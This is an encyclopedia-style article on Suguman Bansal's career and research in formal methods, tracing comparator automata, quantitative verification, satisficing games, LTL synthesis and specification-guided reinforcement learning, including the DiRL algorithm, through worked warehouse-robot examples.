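# Suguman Bansal: Career and Research in Formal Methods and Reinforcement Learning

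## Career outline and basic concepts

Suguman Bansal is a computer scientist and an assistant professor in the School of Computer Science at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. She works in formal methods, which uses mathematics to state exactly what a system should do and to prove or ensure that the system does it. Her papers address how to state a task precisely and then obtain a system that carries it out. She has studied this problem for programs that react to their surroundings, for systems whose behavior has a cost, and more recently for agents that learn by trial and error. On her homepage, Bansal describes her long-term goal as "Trustworthy AI", which she aims to achieve by making it simpler to design, develop and deploy safe and reliable AI systems.

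### Career

The dates come from the curriculum vitae on Bansal's website. She earned a BSc with honors in mathematics and computer science at the Chennai Mathematical Institute in India, where she studied from August 2011 to May 2014, and started graduate work at Rice University in Houston that August. She received her master's degree in September 2016, with a thesis on repeated games under Swarat Chaudhuri, and finished her doctorate under Moshe Vardi in June 2020. From July 2020 to August 2022 she was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) with Rajeev Alur, who had sat on the four-person committee that approved her dissertation, *Automata-Based Quantitative Verification* (2020). She has been at Georgia Tech since January 2023, and in 2026 her profile page there, *Suguman Bansal*, still lists her as an assistant professor.

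At Rice, Bansal developed comparator automata, which compare the totals of two sequences of numbers. At Penn, she began working on reinforcement learning from logical specifications. Her group at Georgia Tech studies what such learning can guarantee and how far it generalizes.

Vardi, a University Professor at Rice, is a central figure in using logic and automata to check programs, chiefly because of a method he published with Pierre Wolper in 1986. In the IEEE Computer Society interview *Finding the Beauty in Computer Science and Engineering* (2025), he recalls how years of consulting for Intel turned that theory into an industrial specification language and then an IEEE standard. Alur, the Zisman Family Professor at Penn, introduced timed automata, which add clocks to finite automata. According to Penn Engineering's profile *Rajeev Alur*, they are a standard model for verifying real-time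 systems. Both have won the Knuth Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, Vardi in 2021 and Alur in 2024.

### Stating a task and checking it

A warehouse robot can illustrate most of the ideas in Bansal's work. The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses one that carries boxes between locations without hitting anything. A very small version of its warehouse might have four places: a loading dock where the robot starts, a packing station it has to reach, a slow side lane, and a crossing where a pallet blocks part of the way.

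A run is the complete record of one attempt. It lists where the robot starts, then each action it takes and where that action leaves it. "Dock, enter the lane, lane, wait, lane, wait, station" is a finite run. Runs can also be infinite, which is the natural model for a machine that nobody plans to switch off.

A specification is a logical formula that separates correct runs from incorrect ones. For the warehouse task, Jothimurugan and colleagues write Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o, which means "eventually reach the goal and always avoid obstacles". Here g is true at the target location, o is true wherever there is an obstacle, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula belongs to linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Eventually g" is true of a run if g holds at some moment in it, and "Always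 ¬o" is true if o is false at every moment. A variant, LTLf, applies the same operators to finite runs and suits tasks that end.

The formula specifies no route or deadline, so a robot that arrives after ten thousand steps satisfies it as fully as one that arrives after ten. A single visit to the station is enough to satisfy "Eventually g". No finite stretch of driving can confirm "Always ¬o", because the next step might be a collision, but one collision violates it. Computer scientists call requirements like "Always ¬o", which a finite part of a run can violate but never confirm, safety properties.

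To check a run against the formula mechanically, one turns the formula into an automaton, an abstract machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence and accepts or rejects it. Three states, "searching", "delivered" and "crashed", are enough for the warehouse task. The automaton starts in "searching" and reads the robot's locations one at a time, storing only its current state however long the run is. If the robot hits an obstacle, the automaton moves permanently to "crashed". If the robot reaches the station, the automaton moves from "searching" to "delivered" and stays there unless the robot later hits an obstacle. It accepts a finite run that ends in "delivered" and an infinite run that enters "delivered" and remains there forever.

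With the task in this form, there are two different jobs to do. One is verification, which starts from a system that already exists. Suppose an engineer has written the robot's control program and wants to know whether it can ever misbehave. Vardi and Wolper build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the specification, and combine it with a model of the program so that the two move in step. They then search the combined machine for a run that the program can produce and the automaton accepts. If they find one, the engineer has a concrete example of the fault. If they find none, the program is correct on all its runs, including the infinitely many that no one could test one by one. Vardi says in the interview that a conference rejected the first version of the paper in 1985 because reviewers thought it looked too simple, though he regards the simplicity as its merit.

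Synthesis constructs a program from the specification alone. In reactive synthesis, the form Bansal has worked on, the program must meet the specification whatever its environment does. If a forklift shares the warehouse, the robot's program must succeed against every sequence of forklift movements. The problem becomes a game between robot and forklift, and a winning strategy for the robot is the program. If the forklift may park forever in the only aisle to the station, no controller can guarantee "Eventually g", and a synthesis algorithm will report that no winning strategy exists. The designer then has to weaken the task or add an assumption, such as that the forklift always eventually moves on.

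### Chance, rewards and reachability

Treating the environment as an opponent is often too pessimistic, because wheels slip and aisles clog up without anyone intending it. The usual model for this kind of uncertainty is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state, and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to one. They depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

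From the dock in the small warehouse, the robot can drive through the crossing or enter the side lane. If it takes the crossing, in one step it either reaches the station or hits the pallet and breaks down permanently, each with probability 0.5. The side lane is safe but congested. At each step in the lane, the robot reaches the station with probability 0.05 and otherwise waits. Once at the station, it stays there.

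A policy is a rule for choosing the robot's action in each situation. In general, a policy can depend on the whole history of the run and can include random choices, but only two simple policies matter in this warehouse: always take the crossing, or always take the lane. How the designer has expressed the task determines which one is better.

The traditional way is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. Suppose the robot earns one point for every step it spends at the station. Since an infinite run could earn infinitely many points, the standard practice is to take a discounted sum, in which each later reward counts for less by a fixed factor γ between 0 and 1:

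r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a successful trip through the crossing is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Half the trips fail and earn nothing, so the crossing policy has an expected value of 4.5. The lane policy always gets there but usually late, and its expected value is only about 2.8. A robot that maximizes the discounted sum will therefore take the crossing and hit the pallet half the time. Raising γ to 0.99 reverses the order, with 49.5 for the crossing and about 82 for the lane. The robot's choice therefore depends on a parameter that the designer may have picked for convenience, even when the warehouse and the goal stay the same.

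A penalty for collisions would fix this case, but the designer would have to decide how large to make it. Jothimurugan and colleagues analyze an MDP with the same structure, using a symbol in place of 0.05. They trace the difficulty to reward design, which mixes up the problem of saying what the agent should accomplish with the problem of finding numbers that help it learn.

Comparing the policies by the specification requires no such tuning. The value of a policy is now the probability that its run satisfies the formula. This probability is 0.5 for the crossing and 1 for the lane, because the chance of still being stuck in the lane after n steps is 0.95 to the power n, which falls below one percent by the hundredth step and approaches zero. The lane is therefore the right choice under the specification, but it may not be what the warehouse owner wanted. An owner who cares about speed has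 to add a deadline to the specification, because "Eventually" doesn't include one.

Specifications also handle tasks that depend on the past. For example, the robot may have to visit the station and then return to the dock. Halfway along the aisle, the correct direction depends on whether it has already been to the station, which a reward based only on the current state and action cannot take into account. An automaton can supply this memory. Combining the robot's location and the automaton's state into a single enlarged state makes "in the aisle, station not yet visited" and "in the aisle, station visited" two different states, so a policy can choose a different action in each.

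The same pairing explains why so much of Bansal's later work concerns reachability, the task of eventually arriving in one of a set of target states. "Eventually g" on its own is an example. Reachability is about the simplest requirement one can place on a run, but *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), which Bansal co-wrote, points out that far richer specifications reduce to it. An LTLf task amounts to reaching a pair in which the automaton accepts. For full LTL, which has infinite runs, the calculation first finds all the enlarged states from which some policy satisfies the specification with probability one, then maximizes the probability of reaching any of them. The first step depends only on which moves are possible, so the exact probabilities matter only in the second. In the warehouse, the pair "station, delivered" is one such state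 because the robot can stay parked there safely forever, so the full task of reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles reduces to reaching that pair.

### Planning and learning

If the designer knows every transition probability, finding the best policy is a planning problem that can be solved without running a robot. Let V(s) be the best achievable probability of success from state s. V is 1 at the station and 0 at the pallet. In every other state, V is the highest value any action gives, where an action's value is the average of V over the places it might lead to. For the lane this gives V = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × V, whose only solution is V = 1. The choice at the dock is then between success probabilities of 0.5 and 1. Larger problems are solved with value iteration, which sets V to zero everywhere except at the target and applies the same rule repeatedly. In the lane, the estimate rises from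 0 to 0.05, then 0.0975, and reaches about 0.64 after twenty rounds and 0.994 after a hundred.

In reinforcement learning, the learner knows the states, the actions and the starting point, but not the transition probabilities that this calculation relies on. Bansal calls this the defining assumption of the field in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the paper for a keynote she gave in 2022. The learner instead has a simulator, which may be a computer model or the physical robot. It can reset the simulator to the start, or take an action and see where it leads. It has to work out everything else from samples. Specification-guided reinforcement learning aims to find, under these conditions, a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification.

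Some algorithms estimate the probabilities explicitly, by counting, and others learn without computing these estimates. Counting is easier to follow. If the robot tries the crossing 100 times and gets through 53 times, its estimate is 0.53. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits how wrong that estimate is likely to be, and Palasamudram and colleagues use it in their learning algorithm. At 95 percent confidence, the error is at most about 0.14 after 100 tries and about 0.014 after 10,000, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times the data.

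For reachability, even a tiny error in a transition probability can change the probability of success from one to zero. Suppose the robot has a one in ten thousand chance of getting through the side lane at each step. Given enough time, the lane policy reaches the station with probability one. If the lane is a dead end, that probability is zero. A learner that watches the robot wait there for a hundred steps will see the same thing in both warehouses about 99 percent of the time.

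## Rice University, 2014 to 2020: automata for quantitative verification and synthesis

Bansal's research at Rice began with game theory. She and Swarat Chaudhuri wanted an algorithm that finds every Nash equilibrium of a game that the same players repeat forever. In a Nash equilibrium, the usual notion of a stable outcome, no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. *Chanakya* (Bansal and Chaudhuri, 2016), a workshop paper, proposed using automata to characterize these equilibria. Bansal developed the proposal in her master's thesis of the same year, *Algorithmic Analysis of Regular Repeated Games*.

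In the thesis, each strategy is a finite automaton whose transitions carry rewards. An example is tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the thesis's version, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. If each round counts half as much as the one before, a player who always cooperates against tit-for-tat earns 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, while a player who always defects earns 4 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 5. The defector's total is higher after one round, equal after two and lower from the third round on.

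An algorithm that looks for equilibria has to compare infinite sequences of rewards like these, possibly infinitely many of them. Bansal knew of no existing method for this, so she built the first comparator automaton, which reads two sequences side by side and decides which has the larger discounted sum.

The resulting algorithm finds all the equilibria among the strategies it is given. Bansal tried it on the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated auctions and a model of Bitcoin. In the Bitcoin model, it found that participants can profit by breaking the protocol's rules, as Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer had already proved by hand. Matching their result is a good check on the method, but someone has to write down the dishonest strategy before the algorithm can evaluate it.

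Bansal received Rice's Andrew Ladd Graduate Fellowship in 2015. In 2016 she won the gold medal in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) student research competition at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages.

### Two obstacles

Comparators were the main subject of Bansal's doctorate under Vardi. In her dissertation, she identifies two obstacles in quantitative verification, the first being that every cost model, a way of combining a sequence of costs into one number, needed its own algorithm.

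Quantitative inclusion is the main example. Given two systems that assign a value to each execution, the problem is to decide whether every execution's value in the first is at most its value in the second. An engineer might use it to check that a new motor never consumes more energy than its specification allows. If the value of an execution is the largest number that keeps recurring in it, the problem is PSPACE-complete: an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and it is as hard as any problem solvable in that much memory. If the value is a long-run average, no algorithm can solve the problem in general. For discounted sums, researchers had algorithms for special cases, but nobody knew whether a general one existed. The techniques also differed, so progress on one way of computing the value helped little with the others.

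The second obstacle is that algorithms handled structure and numbers separately. They first used automata or graphs to work out what the systems could do, then passed the result to a numerical method such as linear programming, which optimizes a quantity under linear constraints. The first phase could leave the second with a very large problem. In Bansal's example, a robot patrols an n-by-n grid that it shares with another moving robot. The graph of possible situations has roughly n⁴ states, about 100 million for a 100-by-100 grid, and the numerical method has to process all of them.

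A comparator is an automaton that performs the numerical comparison. It can run in step with the automata for the systems, so the algorithm no longer needs a separate numerical phase.

### How a comparator works

A comparator for discounted sums reads two sequences, a₀, a₁, a₂, … and b₀, b₁, b₂, …, one pair at a time. In this work the discount factor d is greater than 1 and divides the later values, so the first sequence's total is a₀ + a₁/d + a₂/d² + …, and d = 2 is the same as γ = 0.5 in the earlier notation. Suppose d = 2 and every number in both sequences is 0 or 1.

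Storing both running totals exactly would take more and more memory, because they can gain a binary digit at every step. The comparator stores only a gap g, which is the first sequence's lead measured in units of the latest step. The gap starts at 0. When the comparator reads a pair (a, b), it replaces g with 2g + (a − b). It doubles the old gap because each step is worth half the previous one, so the same lead is twice as many new units.

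The remaining steps are together worth at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 unit. The first total is therefore certain to be larger once g exceeds 1, and certain to be smaller once g falls below −1. Until then, g can only be −1, 0 or 1. These three values and the two final outcomes make five states, which are enough for sequences of any length.

Here is the comparator's run on (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …):

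| Step | a | b | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 × 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 |

The gap exceeds 1 at the third step, so the first total is larger (1 versus 0.5). If the second sequence is (0, 1, 1, 1, …) instead, its total is also 1, and the gap stays at 1 forever. If a run never shows which total is larger, the totals are exactly equal, because the difference that a gap of 1 represents halves at every step.

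Four states are enough if the comparator tests only whether the first total is at most the second. At g = −1, the first total can still equal the second but can no longer exceed it, so the comparator can already accept. Bansal shows that, for larger weights, the number of states grows in proportion to the largest weight.

The construction requires d to be an integer so that the gap stays a whole number. With d = 3/2, the update is 1.5g + (a − b), and the limits for a verdict are 2 and −2. If the differences between the sequences are 1, −1, 0 and −1, the gap takes the values 1, 1/2, 3/4 and 1/8. The denominator doubles with every step, so the gap never repeats a value, and no finite set of states can represent all its possible values.

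In *Comparator Automata in Quantitative Verification*, Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi (2022) prove that, for a rational discount factor d greater than 1, a finite-state comparator exists if and only if d is an integer. Earlier work had supplied the key step for factors between 1 and 2, and they extend it to larger non-integers. Their argument uses an infinite sequence whose discounted total is exactly 1, although no finite initial part of it settles whether the total will end up above or below 1. A finite-state comparator would have to be in the same state after two initial parts of different lengths, so both would need exactly the same contribution from the steps that follow. This condition gives a polynomial equation for d with integer coefficients and a leading coefficient of 1 or −1, and the only rational solutions to such an equation are integers.

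The theorem excludes most discount factors used in reinforcement learning. For example, γ = 0.9 corresponds to d = 10/9, and γ = 0.99 to d = 100/99. The smallest integer factor, d = 2, corresponds to γ = 0.5, which halves the weight of rewards at each step.

The same general algorithm solves quantitative inclusion for any cost model that has a finite-state comparator. Such a comparator exists for the largest recurring value, but not for the long-run average.

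### Discounted-sum inclusion

To check inclusion for discounted sums, the algorithm runs the two systems side by side on the same actions and feeds their weights to the comparator. If a system can carry out the same actions in several ways, the run with the largest discounted sum determines the system's value. The algorithm therefore searches for a run of the first system with a larger discounted sum than every run of the second on the same actions.

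For integer discount factors, Bansal and colleagues use this method to prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete. The best previous algorithm needed exponential time. The result assumes that the weights are in unary, where a weight of 5 takes five symbols.

The older approach first converts the second system into a deterministic automaton, which has only one run for each sequence of actions, and then solves a linear program. With weights up to 4, this conversion can turn ten states into more than a million. The comparator method avoids the conversion, but it must check whether one automaton accepts everything another accepts. Practical programs for that check also take exponential time and memory in the worst case.

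Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi tested both approaches for a paper at the 2018 Computer-Aided Verification conference (CAV). Their tool QuIP implemented the comparator approach, and DetLP implemented the linear-programming approach. No standard benchmarks existed, so they generated random automata, with 50 pairs for each setting and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. The first automaton in each pair had 10 states and the second had up to 1,500. As the second grew, QuIP's median running time increased linearly and DetLP's quadratically. But DetLP solved more of the problems, because QuIP often ran out of memory during the final check. Bansal suggested trying QuIP first with a short time limit and switching to DetLP if that failed.

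In a CAV paper the following year, Bansal and Vardi removed the bottleneck. They observed that "the first total is at most the second" is a safety property, since any violation shows up in a finite part of the two sequences. For automata that express safety properties, a much simpler procedure can replace the most computationally demanding operation in the final check. This reduces the worst-case growth for an automaton with n states from 2^(n log n) to 2^n, up to constants in the exponents. The new procedure can also build the automaton piece by piece and stop as soon as it finds a counterexample.

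The improved tool, QuIPFly, solved every test problem well within the 900-second limit, including pairs in which both automata had about 1,500 states. QuIP struggled to solve half of the problems above 1,000 states. On 50 pairs with 75 states each, QuIPFly was between 100 and 10,000 times faster than DetLP, even though QuIPFly was written in Python and DetLP in C++, which usually runs much faster. The tests show that QuIPFly is faster on random automata with integer discount factors, but random automata may differ greatly from models of real systems.

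Bansal's dissertation gives an approximation algorithm for non-integer factors between 1 and 2, limited to finite sequences. It is an anytime algorithm, so a user can interrupt it and still get a result. In each round it either gives a definite yes or no, or establishes that the first system exceeds the second by at most a small margin, which it halves in the next round. If inclusion fails, the algorithm will eventually detect it, but otherwise it may keep refining the margin forever. The algorithm is least practical for factors closest to 1, because the worst-case time for a given precision is exponential in 1/(d − 1)², which is 81 for γ = 0.9 and 9,801 for γ = 0.99.

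### Satisficing

Comparators also led Bansal to pose quantitative synthesis problems differently. Researchers usually model such a problem as a game on a graph, in which two players move a token from state to state and each move has a numerical weight. One player tries to minimize the discounted total of the weights and the other tries to maximize it. Most algorithms compute the optimal value, although a designer may only need the total to stay below some limit.

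In *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) study the second question. They take the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", from the economist Herbert Simon. Given a threshold v, the satisficing problem asks whether a player has a strategy that keeps the total on the required side of v whatever the opponent does. Their motivating example is a robot that must work within its battery life but does not need to minimize its power use. The example suits the discounted sum less well than it suits the question, because a unit of charge drains a real battery equally on the first step and the tenth.

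The standard way to find the optimum is value iteration, with a maximum or minimum over moves in place of the average used for MDPs. After each round, the true optimum lies in a known interval around the current estimate, and with d = 2 the interval halves every time. The algorithm can stop once the threshold falls outside the interval. A threshold close to the optimum takes many rounds, and the optimum isn't known in advance. In the worst case, the number of rounds is proportional to the number of states |V|, which is lower than the |V|² in Bansal's summary of her dissertation. The numbers also get longer with each round, which slows exact arithmetic.

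For integer discount factors, the comparator method avoids this arithmetic. It writes the threshold as a sequence. For example, 1.5 becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, …) when d = 2. It then compares the game's costs with that sequence and adds the comparator's state to each game state. The player then only has to reach the favorable verdict or avoid the unfavorable one, and checking whether the player can do so takes time proportional to the size of the enlarged game. With |E| possible moves, a largest weight of μ and a threshold sequence of length n, the total time is proportional to (|V| + |E|) × μ × n.

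The factor μ is a drawback because the computation needed for value iteration grows only with the number of digits in the weights. Bansal and colleagues reply that one can scale the weights down, but the method needs whole-number weights, so scaling is exact only if the weights have a common divisor greater than 1.

They tested the methods on 291 games derived from LTLf formulas, with random weights and d = 2. Value iteration for the optimum solved only games with fewer than 200 states, while the comparator method solved games with more than 50,000. The comparator method's running time also stayed steady as they changed the threshold, whereas value iteration slowed sharply when the threshold was near the optimum.

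Satisficing also combines more easily with logical specifications. Suppose a robot must eventually visit a station, where waiting has cost 0 and the visit has cost 1. With d = 2, a visit after k steps of waiting has a discounted cost of 1/2ᵏ. Waiting one more step always lowers the cost, but waiting forever violates the specification, so no optimal strategy exists. The robot can still meet a threshold of 0.1 by waiting four steps before the visit, which lowers the cost to 0.0625. In general, the comparator can be combined with the automaton for the specification to produce a parity game, a standard kind of game in which the winner depends on which states recur forever.

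Bansal continued this work after leaving Rice. At the AI conference AAAI in 2022, she, Lydia Kavraki, Vardi and Andrew Wells published a paper on synthesis from satisficing and temporal goals. They showed that finite-state comparators do exist for approximations of the discounted sum when the discount factor is between 1 and 2. In 2023, she, Senthil Rajasekaran and Vardi applied satisficing goals to systems with several agents, the setting of her master's thesis.

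### Asynchronous programs, coordination and Lisa

Bansal's other main subject in these years was reactive synthesis from purely logical specifications. On Chaudhuri's advice, she interned with Kedar Namjoshi at Nokia Bell Labs in New Jersey in the summer of 2017, and she returned in 2018. In her dissertation, she calls their daily brainstorming sessions "tiring yet immensely fulfilling". The collaboration led to two papers with Namjoshi and Yaniv Sa'ar.

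The first, *Synthesis of Asynchronous Reactive Programs from Temporal Specifications* (CAV 2018), drops the usual assumption that a program and its environment take turns, so the program can miss some of the environment's moves. For example, a forklift might enter and leave an aisle between two readings of a robot's sensor. The robot's program has to meet its specification whatever the timing.

The second paper, *Synthesis of Coordination Programs from Linear Temporal Specifications* (POPL 2020), is about programs that coordinate other programs. In a warehouse where each robot already has its own controller, a coordinator might decide which robot may use the crossing next, so that the whole system satisfies an LTL formula.

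Bansal developed Lisa, a synthesis tool for LTLf, with Yong Li, Lucas Tabajara and Vardi, who also co-wrote a later prize-winning paper with her. They presented the work at AAAI in 2020. Such tools typically turn the formula into a deterministic automaton and then solve a game on it. Building the automaton is often the harder step, because its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. One remedy is to split a long specification into parts, build an automaton for each and combine the results.

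Lisa combines two ways of storing these automata. An explicit representation lists every state and transition, which makes it easy to shrink an automaton to its smallest equivalent but takes a lot of memory. A symbolic representation encodes states as strings of bits and describes the transitions with Boolean formulas. It can take far less memory, but it makes the automaton harder to shrink.

Bansal and two colleagues used Lisa to generate the games for their satisficing experiments and called it the state of the art, although two of the three had helped develop it. SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools, provides a less partial measure. Lisa placed third in the 2023 LTLf realizability track, according to Bansal's *awards and honors* page. Tools in that track decide whether any program can meet a given specification.

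In 2017 Bansal received the Rice Engineering Alumni Graduate Grant, which goes to one graduate student a year. MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department named her a Rising Star in 2018, and Rice's School of Engineering made her a Future Faculty Fellow in 2019.

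## University of Pennsylvania, 2020 to 2022: reinforcement learning from logical specifications

As a postdoctoral researcher, Bansal held a Computing Innovation Fellowship from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Computing Research Association (CRA). Her curriculum vitae lists the award at $240,910, with Alur as principal investigator. In 2021 MIT chose her as a Rising Star for the second time. *Assured Autonomy* (Bansal, 2021), her entry for that program, described her focus as generating intelligent systems automatically from high-level specifications.

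Her synthesis work at Rice had assumed that the designer knows every move the environment can make. At Penn she worked with Alur, Osbert Bastani and Kishor Jothimurugan on systems that have to learn about their environment by trial and error.

They started from the double role of rewards, which have to define success and also guide the learner towards it. Rewarding the warehouse robot only when it reaches the station states the task accurately, but a robot that starts out moving at random may never receive a reward to learn from. Rewarding it for getting closer gives it feedback at every step, but it may then stop at the wall nearest the station and stay there. When a specification defines success, any rewards the algorithm still uses only have to guide the learner.

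### Tasks that discounted rewards cannot express

One obvious plan is to translate the specification into a reward function automatically and then run a standard algorithm. The 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues shows how this can fail in an MDP built like the small warehouse, except that the chance of getting through the side lane at each step is ε instead of 0.05. With one point for every step at the goal, the expected discounted sums are:

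- crossing: γ / (2(1 − γ))
- lane: εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε))

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, the crossing scores 49.5 and the lane about 32.8, although only the lane is certain to reach the goal. The lane scored higher with the same γ when ε was 0.05. At 0.005, the average wait in the lane is 200 steps, so discounting reduces its score below the crossing's.

By these two formulas, the lane scores higher only if ε is greater than (1 − γ)/γ. That threshold is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999. A designer who knew ε could choose a γ close enough to 1, but in reinforcement learning ε is unknown, and for every γ some values of ε fall below the threshold.

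Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that for some reachability tasks, no combination of reward function and discount factor gives the right policy under all possible transition probabilities. Suppose some combination did. It would have to work in a warehouse where the crossing is always clear and the lane is a dead end, so taking the crossing must yield more reward there than taking the lane, by some margin. Because of discounting, the rewards after some step t total at most half that margin.

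Suppose the warehouse is slightly different: the lane opens so rarely that the robot will almost certainly still be waiting at step t, and the crossing occasionally fails. The expected rewards hardly change, so the crossing still has the higher one. But the robot is now certain to reach the station, with probability one, only if it takes the lane, so the reward function favors the wrong route. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history of the run.

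The theorem concerns exactly optimal policies. In the altered warehouse, the robot's loss equals the crossing's failure rate, which may be very small, but in the tutorial's example the robot loses half its chance of success.

Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward solves part of the problem. A robot that earns one point per step after it arrives has a long-run average of 1 no matter how late it arrives. Alur and colleagues show that this approach works for all reachability and safety tasks. It fails for "visit b infinitely often" if the designer has to write the reward rule without knowing the environment's states. They leave open whether a rule tailored to those states could succeed. Long-run averages are also as sensitive to tiny changes in probability as the specifications are, so the translation does not make learning easier.

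### Why PAC guarantees are impossible

An algorithm might still learn directly from the specification. Ideally, it would have a PAC guarantee, and the number of samples it needs would depend on the size of the problem, the tolerated error and the required confidence, but not on the unknown probabilities. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards. Alur and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists for safety specifications, and the tutorial gives the argument for reachability specifications.

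The argument compares two MDPs that look almost identical. In warehouse terms, a robot stands at a door that may open onto the station. It can wait there or turn into a lane and wait at a second door, but it cannot come back from the lane. In warehouse A, the first door never opens and the second opens with probability x at each step. In warehouse B, these probabilities are swapped. In either warehouse, the robot reaches the station with probability one if it waits at the door that can open.

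Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to return a near-optimal policy after 10,000 samples. If x is one in ten million, the chance that a door opens during those samples is at most about one in a thousand. Both doors will almost always stay shut, so the samples will look the same in both warehouses and the algorithm will return the same policy for each. Waiting at the first door fails in A, and entering the lane fails in B, even after a fixed wait if x is small enough. The same argument works for any larger number of samples with a smaller x, so the result rules out every sample bound, however fast it grows.

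In the formal proof for safety, the algorithm runs on a third MDP, in which the rare event never happens. The guarantee would require the algorithm to produce mostly good policies for the first MDP with probability at least 0.8, and the same for the second. No policy is good for both, so these outcomes are mutually exclusive and their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6.

In parallel, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin showed more generally that PAC guarantees are possible for exactly those LTL formulas whose truth depends only on a fixed number of initial steps. For other formulas, guarantees require extra knowledge about the environment or hold only in the limit. Bansal pursued both options at Georgia Tech.

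### Tasks with a deadline

The formulas that Yang, Littman and Carbin identified include those for any task with a fixed deadline of H steps. For these tasks, the simplest translation into rewards is correct. It gives a reward of 1 after H steps if the run satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward equals the probability of success.

A deadline also removes the problem with the two doors. If the robot has 100 steps and x is one in ten million, even the best policy succeeds with a probability of at most one in 100,000. Choosing the wrong door can lower the probability of success by no more than that, so an algorithm that cannot tell the warehouses apart can still be close to optimal. But the designer has to choose H, and a robot that arrives one step late counts as a failure.

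Three practical difficulties remain even with a deadline. Rewards are sparse when they come only at the end, so the learner may explore for a long time before it receives any. The right action can also depend on what has already happened, but the learner can handle this by adding an automaton's state to its own state. Finally, learning tends to be short-sighted.

In her 2022 keynote paper, Bansal illustrates short-sightedness with nine rooms in a three-by-three grid. An agent starts in the bottom-left room and has to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room before going to the top-right one. An obstacle stands on the way to the top-left room, so earlier algorithms learned to go to the bottom-right room, which is easier to reach. No direct path leads from there to the top-right room, so this choice made the rest of the task very hard.

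### DiRL

The team's answer was DiRL, an algorithm that plans over the parts of a specification and learns each part separately. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. DiRL takes specifications in SPECTRL, a language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani had introduced in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), before Bansal joined them. SPECTRL has four constructions: "achieve b", "φ ensuring b", "φ₁; φ₂" for one task followed by another, and "φ₁ or φ₂" for a choice. The nine-room task looks like this:

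((achieve top-left or achieve bottom-right); achieve top-right) ensuring no collision

DiRL first converts the formula into an abstract graph. Each vertex is a region of the environment, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to another safely. The graph for the nine-room task has four vertices and four edges, which form two paths from the start to the top-right room. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows one of these paths safely. The graph comes from the formula alone, so it does not show where the walls are.

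DiRL then trains a separate neural network for each edge it needs. It still uses rewards, but it generates them from the specification. It rewards the agent for approaching the next region and penalizes it for unsafe states. After training, it runs the policy many times to estimate the probability of success.

The order of training matters because the agent should practice leaving a room from the positions where it arrives. DiRL therefore follows Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, which always extends the best path found so far. Suppose the agent learns to reach the bottom-right room with probability 0.95 and the top-left room with probability 0.8. DiRL continues from the bottom-right room first, using the positions where the agent arrives there as starting points to train a policy for reaching the top-right room. If that policy succeeds with probability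 0.05, the whole path succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

The top-left room, which the agent reaches with probability 0.8, is now the best place to continue from. If the agent gets from there to the top-right room with probability 0.9, this path succeeds with probability 0.72. DiRL returns the two policies on this path and a rule for switching between them when the agent reaches the top-left room. Because Dijkstra's algorithm adds lengths and these probabilities have to be multiplied, DiRL gives each edge the length −log P, where P is the edge's success probability. The shortest path is then the one with the highest product of probabilities.

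The product is a lower bound on the probability that the combined policy satisfies the specification, apart from errors in estimating P. DiRL does not guarantee an optimal policy. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best path when edge lengths are fixed, but here an edge's length depends on where the agent arrived from. DiRL also fixes one path in advance, although the best continuation may differ between two positions in the same room. It also needs a simulator that can restart from any state the agent has already visited. A physical robot would have to rerun the earlier policies to return to that state.

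Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL in simulation on the nine rooms, a 16-room version and a robot arm that handles a block. The 16-room tests used five specifications of increasing length. The arm's state consists of 25 numbers, and its basic task is to approach the block, grip it, lift it and carry it to a target. The team compared DiRL with SPECTRL's original learning algorithm and with four other approaches: TLTL, which derives rewards from a temporal logic; QRM and HRM, which use automata that output rewards; and R-AVI, which also plans over regions.

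In the 16-room environment with all doors open, DiRL learned good policies for all five specifications, while none of the competing methods got past the second. The number of samples DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. The tutorial's learning curves for this kind of task extend to about 4 million samples for the shortest and 17.5 million for the longest. For the robot arm, the tutorial reports fewer than 400,000 samples.

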